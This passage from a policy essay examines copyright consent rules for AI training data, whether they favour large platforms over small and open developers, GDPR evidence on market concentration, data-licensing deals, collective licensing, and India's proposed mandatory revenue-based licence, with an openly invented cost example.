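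The publishers of Dolma and FineWeb released them under an open licence that covers the collection but not the individual documents. Kandpal and colleagues explain that the people who wrote those documents still control the copyright in them. A developer who downloads FineWeb therefore has the compiler's permission but may still need permission from each document's copyright holder.

Open developers can reduce the risk by publishing less. LAION released only links, but links decay. Longpre and colleagues cite a study in which 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 had disappeared ten years later. The Apertus team published the software to rebuild its corpus from existing public datasets. This avoids distributing a new copy, but it works only while someone else keeps hosting the text. Fan and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the effect of respecting publishers' wishes. They withheld the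 New York Times articles behind their memorisation tests because of copyright, so other researchers can't fully repeat the experiment.

Commercial developers have had reason to notice that what they publish about their training data can be used against them in court. Reddit's suit against Anthropic, for example, relies partly on Anthropic's own published research. Longpre and colleagues think that scrutiny over copyright has discouraged developers from documenting their sources. A developer that wants to avoid future lawsuits can respect more opt-outs, or it can stop describing its data, which is much easier. Secrecy is not complete protection, however, since a court can order a company to disclose what it copied.

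## Whether consent rules favour large platforms

A developer that wants to respect every website's terms has to get permission from each website. Most of the work is the same for a large developer as for a small one. The developer has to find the right person at the platform, agree on what it may copy, have lawyers check the contract and connect to the platform's feed. A platform avoids nearly all of this work for its own users' posts, because it can cover every user by changing one clause in its terms and sending one notice.

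For this reason, many people think consent rules favour platforms. In *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from India's industry department (DPIIT), a government committee concluded that requiring developers to negotiate with each copyright owner would create "substantial entry barriers", partly because established companies have already collected their data. The committee also cited a warning from the law professors Sag, Samuelson and Sprigman that those companies can use their existing models to generate synthetic training data, which a newcomer cannot do. A consent rule introduced after companies have scraped their data may therefore protect them from new competitors.

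### An illustrative example

Suppose three developers each want a billion forum posts (all the figures here are invented). A platform owner with $2 billion to spend on AI this year already holds a billion posts by its own users, and it spends $2 million on new terms, a notice and an opt-out page. A well-funded laboratory, also with $2 billion, and a small open project with $10 million must each license the posts from 20 other platforms. Each deal requires $250,000 of legal and technical work, plus a flat fee of $3 million to the platform.

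The table shows what each developer pays, and the share of its budget, under three sets of terms.

| Developer | 20 deals with flat fees | 20 deals with no fees | One standard contract, with a fee of 3% of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | $2m (0.1%) | $2m (0.1%) | $2m (0.1%) |
| Laboratory | $65m (3.25%) | $5m (0.25%) | $60.25m (3%) |
| Open project | $65m (650%) | $5m (50%) | $0.55m (5.5%) |

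With flat fees, the open project cannot buy the posts. Waiving the fees still leaves 20 negotiations, which take up half its budget. It can afford the posts comfortably only when one contract replaces the 20 and the price depends on the buyer's size. The gap between the laboratory and the open project therefore comes from assuming that a deal costs every buyer the same, and it widens with each extra deal.

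The platform owner's cost advantage over the laboratory depends on a different assumption, that its own users wrote all the posts it needs. If it had to license half of them from ten other platforms, it would spend $34.5 million, a little over half of what the laboratory would spend.

The owner's lead also depends on being allowed to treat users' silence as permission. If the law required users to opt in and one in ten did, the owner would be left with 100 million posts. But the other platforms would also have only a tenth of their posts to sell, so the laboratory would need 200 deals instead of 20. An opt-in rule would remove most of the owner's cheap supply without making it easier for outsiders to compete.

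### A model of consent and competition

In *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, written well before AI companies wanted forum posts, Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015) modelled how privacy rules affect competition between firms that rely on data. They found that consent-based rules may most benefit firms with a wide range of services, and that small and new firms suffer most.

Consent rules can favour large platforms because each request for consent takes some of the user's time and attention, and a firm with many services can cover them all with one request. Suppose a user would pay ten cents to avoid answering a request. She has already said yes to a large portal that offers news, email and a plumbing forum. Tradetalk has a better plumbing forum, but if the improvement is worth only five cents to her, she will stay with the portal rather than answer another request. Project DisCo,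 a technology policy site, calls this a switching cost, which can keep people with a company they know even when a newcomer offers something better.

If both forums charged for membership, Tradetalk could make up the difference by cutting its price. Free forums have no price to cut, so Campbell and colleagues expect the effect to be worst in markets such as the advertising-supported internet.

An outside AI developer is in an even weaker position than Tradetalk. It usually offers no service to the people who wrote the posts, so they have no reason to spend ten cents' worth of effort on its request.

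### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR, which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018, has been the main test of what consent rules do in practice. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used around that date. These vendors supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many collect personal data.

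The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports that websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15 per cent in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors than the others, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent.

The rise in concentration fits the claim that privacy rules favour large firms, but consent does not seem to have caused it. *Data minimization & concentration*, Johnson and Shriver's slides for a talk, lists three ways the GDPR could affect competition. People may find it easier to consent to a few firms they recognise, larger firms have more resources for compliance, and websites may choose large vendors because their products or their compliance are better. Johnson and colleagues found that most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data and from the growing relative shares of vendors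 owned by Google and Facebook, not from websites' consent requests. These results give little support to the mechanism in Campbell and colleagues' model, though they suggest that websites felt safer with well-known vendors.

The overall effect had also disappeared by the end of 2018. It lasted only among advertising vendors, the category regulators examined most closely. This suggests that the effect on competition depends on how strictly companies expect regulators to enforce the rules.

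In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects on phone apps. They used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of which apps people want and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one, they estimated that the GDPR reduced both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

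Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group, so it probably overestimated how many apps the GDPR drove out. If Google had tightened its own rules for the store in the same months, for example, a before-and-after comparison would count those departures as effects of the GDPR too. A good control group is hard to find because the GDPR also covers foreign apps that serve people in Europe. The one-third figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate. It also doesn't show that large developers gained the users of the apps that left.

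### From advertising and apps to AI training

Training data differs from advertising data in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect on competition. A website that drops a vendor can take it back months later. But a developer that copied the web before sites objected keeps its copy, while a newcomer has to work with today's permissions. Any advantage that consent rules give established AI companies may therefore last longer than the one Johnson and colleagues measured.

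App developers could also comply by collecting less data, since a torch app, for example, doesn't need anyone's contacts. But a general language model needs a great deal of text, though the experiments with opted-out websites suggest it can do without some of it.

The GDPR has let companies such as Meta train AI models without asking for consent, so the European evidence so far covers only how a general privacy law affected websites and apps. No large market has yet tried a strict opt-in rule for AI training, so claims about its effect on competition still rest mostly on theory.

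### What licences cost and who buys them

The market for data licences provides more direct evidence, but most contracts are secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals found in public sources, only 16 of which had a disclosed amount. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google in six and the much smaller Perplexity in three. Together they account for 45 per cent of the deals. Their true share may be lower, since a purchase by OpenAI is more likely to make the news than one by an unknown start-up.

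In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) examine 78 deals and also describe the market as relatively concentrated. The table lists some of the prices they report.

| Content | Price | How the price works |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp's journalism, to OpenAI | Over $250 million over five years | Access to a whole collection |
| Dotdash Meredith's magazines and websites, to OpenAI | $16 million a year | Access to a whole collection |
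| HarperCollins books | $5,000 per title, half to the author | Per item |
| Independent music | €0.30 to €2 per track | Per item |
| Video footage | $1 to $4 per minute | Per item |

A price per item is easier for a small buyer. A hundred hours of video would cost between $6,000 and $24,000, which a university group could afford. But large text collections are mostly licensed for a fixed fee that covers limited-time access, so a developer that can use only a tenth of a collection may still have to pay for all of it.

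Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most licences are non-exclusive and that News Corp's, an exception, cost the buyer more. Non-exclusive licensing is an important reply to the fixed-cost argument. Copying data does not use it up, so a platform can license the same posts to many laboratories. Google's licence from Reddit, for example, did not prevent OpenAI from buying one.

A platform could offer small developers a lower price, as software companies do for students, because one more copy costs it almost nothing. That might work for a start-up that keeps its corpus private, but not for an open developer that publishes the posts. Non-exclusive licences can therefore let new companies into the market while still excluding open developers.

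Large buyers can also offer things that small ones lack. OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credits for its own API. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that once a publisher builds products on one company's API, switching to another becomes expensive.

### Why the money goes to whoever holds the collection

Platforms would probably have a strong position in this market even without special help from the law. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) explains that adding a single work to a huge training corpus often has almost no value. If Ana's post about the leak is worth a third of a cent to a developer, no one will spend even a dollar negotiating for it. A million such posts are worth about $3,300, and a billion are worth about $3.3 million, which is enough to pay for a contract. Someone therefore has to collect the posts before anyone will buy them, and Tradetalk has already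 collected them.

The people who create the content receive little of the money. Jia and colleagues found only six deals that shared revenue with them, and only one of those had a publicly disclosed figure, $2,500. Disclosed payments in the deals without such sharing totalled $677.3 million. In a smaller sample of 24 major deals, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found seven that paid the original creators. *Le Monde*'s journalists did unusually well, winning a quarter of the revenue with the help of their unions. Forum users have neither a union nor an employer to bargain with.

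Jia and colleagues think this could eventually hurt AI developers too, because people who earn nothing from their data have less reason to keep producing good data. This is plausible for photographers and reporters, but less convincing for plumbers on a forum, because they gave advice for free long before anyone wanted to train AI on it.

### Free scraping also favours rich companies

Abolishing consent rules would not necessarily help small developers, because the alternative in most countries is to scrape data first and argue about whether it was legal later. A large company can afford to do that. Anthropic is still one of the leading AI companies despite its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, whereas a $1.5 million claim could close an open project.

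The news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles while their dispute continued. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. He wrote that it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from multiple sources. This is close to the fixed-cost argument, and he was particularly concerned about models that Indian companies are developing. But the ruling directly benefited OpenAI, which signs more licences than anyone else in Jia and colleagues' list, so at least some licences are evidently viable for it.

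Small developers would benefit more from a clear legal exception than from a defence they have to argue in court. Japan's exception, as DPIIT describes it, covers commercial training and gives copyright owners no opt-out. Developers must still avoid unreasonably harming the owner's interests, for example by competing with the work in the market. That condition leaves some uncertainty, but far less than American fair use does, so a small Japanese project needs less money for lawyers.

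### Data matters less to those without computers

In the invented example, the open project has $10 million and the laboratory has $2 billion. Even if every post were free, the open project could not afford the computing power to train a model that matches the laboratory's. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe data and computing power as complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Developers can replace some data with computing power by generating synthetic text, but nobody has measured how much they can replace.

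Consent rules are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for small projects competing with the largest companies. They matter more for modest models. A developer can adapt an existing model into an assistant for apprentice plumbers for a few thousand dollars, so permission to use Tradetalk's posts could easily be the largest expense.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are only some months behind the strongest closed models. The gap would probably be longer if data licences were shutting out everyone except a few American companies. But these Chinese companies have large budgets, so their success is weak evidence about whether small developers can compete. It is also weak evidence about the effect of obeying consent rules, because a company can publish its model without revealing what it copied or whether it had permission.

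### What people get in return for less competition

Consent rules can be worth having even if they reduce competition. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, reports that the GDPR made European apps less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on that benefit when they estimated what consumers lost. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been viable only because they could collect data that people would have preferred to keep private.

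The same is true of AI training. If Ana's customer does not want a model to learn about his illness, telling him that his refusal makes things harder for start-ups does not address his objection.

But this defence works only for rules that give people a real choice. A clause in Tradetalk's user agreement harms competition as a consent rule does, because outsiders still have to negotiate with Tradetalk, but it gives Ana almost none of the protection. An opt-out that she can find and use is better, and separate opt-in consent is better still, though it leaves everyone with much less data.

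### Collective licensing

If the number of separate deals is the main obstacle for small developers, collective licensing is an obvious solution. Many copyright owners let one society license their works together and share out the fees, so developers need fewer deals. Music societies have long done this for radio stations and concert halls.

A voluntary society can license only its members' works, and Ana is unlikely to join one. Extended collective licensing laws allow a society that represents enough authors of one kind of work to also license the same kind of work by authors who never joined. Those non-members are entitled to payment on equal terms and can opt out. If the society can't find an author, it keeps her money for a minimum number of years in case she comes forward.

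According to DPIIT, the US Copyright Office has suggested considering this system as a fallback and prefers it to a compulsory licence because fixed royalty rates are hard to undo. In Britain, an opt-out for AI training is no longer the government's preferred policy. In October 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee asked ministers what they were doing to support the "emerging collective licensing market" (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

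The Indian committee was less enthusiastic. A society that controls a whole category of works can demand a very high price, which a large company is better able to pay. A model that learns from text, music and video would need licences from several societies. Some kinds of work have no society, probably including forum posts unless a writers' society took them on. Collective licensing would still help the open project by replacing many negotiations with a few. But the project might still be unable to afford the licences, because a society has no particular reason to charge smaller buyers less.

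### India's proposed mandatory licence

The committee proposed going further by letting any developer train on any copyrighted work to which it had lawful access. Copyright owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a percentage of their global revenue from the resulting AI system. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years, and the parties could challenge it in court. A new non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to societies for each kind of work, which would pay registered owners.

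The table compares this plan with the two alternatives.

| | Separate deals with platforms | Extended collective licence | India's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each developer, usually before training | Each developer, at a negotiated price | Developers that earn revenue from their models |
| Who gets the money | Mostly platforms and publishers | Authors, including those who never joined the society | Copyright owners who register their works |
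| Who may refuse | The platform, and sometimes its users | The society, and any author who opts out | No copyright owner |
| Who can enter | Developers that can afford many contracts | Developers that can afford the society's price | Anyone with lawful access, with no fee before training |

The committee did not propose a rate, but it mentioned an Indian case in which radio stations had to pay music owners 2 per cent of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a company that earned $20 billion from its models would owe $400 million, a start-up that earned $500,000 would owe $10,000, and an open project with no revenue would owe nothing. This outcome is much like the third column of the invented example, in which the open project could afford the posts.

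The royalty would also apply to companies now earning money from models they trained before the law passed. This would reduce the advantage of having scraped early, which most consent rules do not address.

According to the paper, owners would receive their share once a system "generates profits", but the plan bases the royalty on revenue, so a start-up that is losing money would still have to pay. India's electronics ministry suggested exempting companies below a minimum revenue. Most of the committee thought this unnecessary because small companies would owe small amounts.

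Royalties would also be a problem for open developers, because anyone who licenses out a model or its training data would have to make sure that somebody pays the royalty, for example by writing the duty into the licence. A university that puts a model online for free could be responsible for royalties on what thousands of strangers earn with it. Many open licences let people use a model without reporting anything to its maker, so the university might have to make its licence less open.

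Ana would lose her right to refuse and might get little in return. She would have to register her post to receive anything, and the payment would probably be worth less than her time. Developers would disclose only general categories of data, such as text from social media, so she would not learn whether anyone had used her post. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) welcomes replacing permission for training with payment from revenue, but objects that only copyright owners would benefit, when AI affects a much broader range of people and institutions.

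Other critics want India to leave more to the market. The policy institute Takshashila (2026) prefers an opt-out for public data and commercial licences for private collections. CUTS's *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* warn that fixing a system in law too early could rule out market-based solutions. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, sat on the committee and dissented. It wanted owners of public content to use machine-readable opt-outs, and owners of content behind a login or paywall to rely on contracts. Its proposal would write into law much of the power that platforms now claim through their terms.

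The plan is still only a proposal, and it seems to have stalled. The committee promised a second paper, on the works that AI produces, by February 2026. On 4 October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it had not appeared. The Delhi ruling has also weakened the case for urgency. Justice Bansal found, provisionally, that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles was not infringement under existing Indian law. If that view prevails, the plan would make AI companies pay for something they can already do for free, which would give them good reason to oppose it.

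Even if India adopted the licence, platforms would keep some control, because developers would still need lawful access and could not use the licence to get past a paywall or a technical protection measure. Tradetalk could therefore move Ana's post behind a login and charge developers for access. Developers would then pay Tradetalk for access and the new collecting body for the right to train. The open project would again need a separate deal with every platform that did the same.
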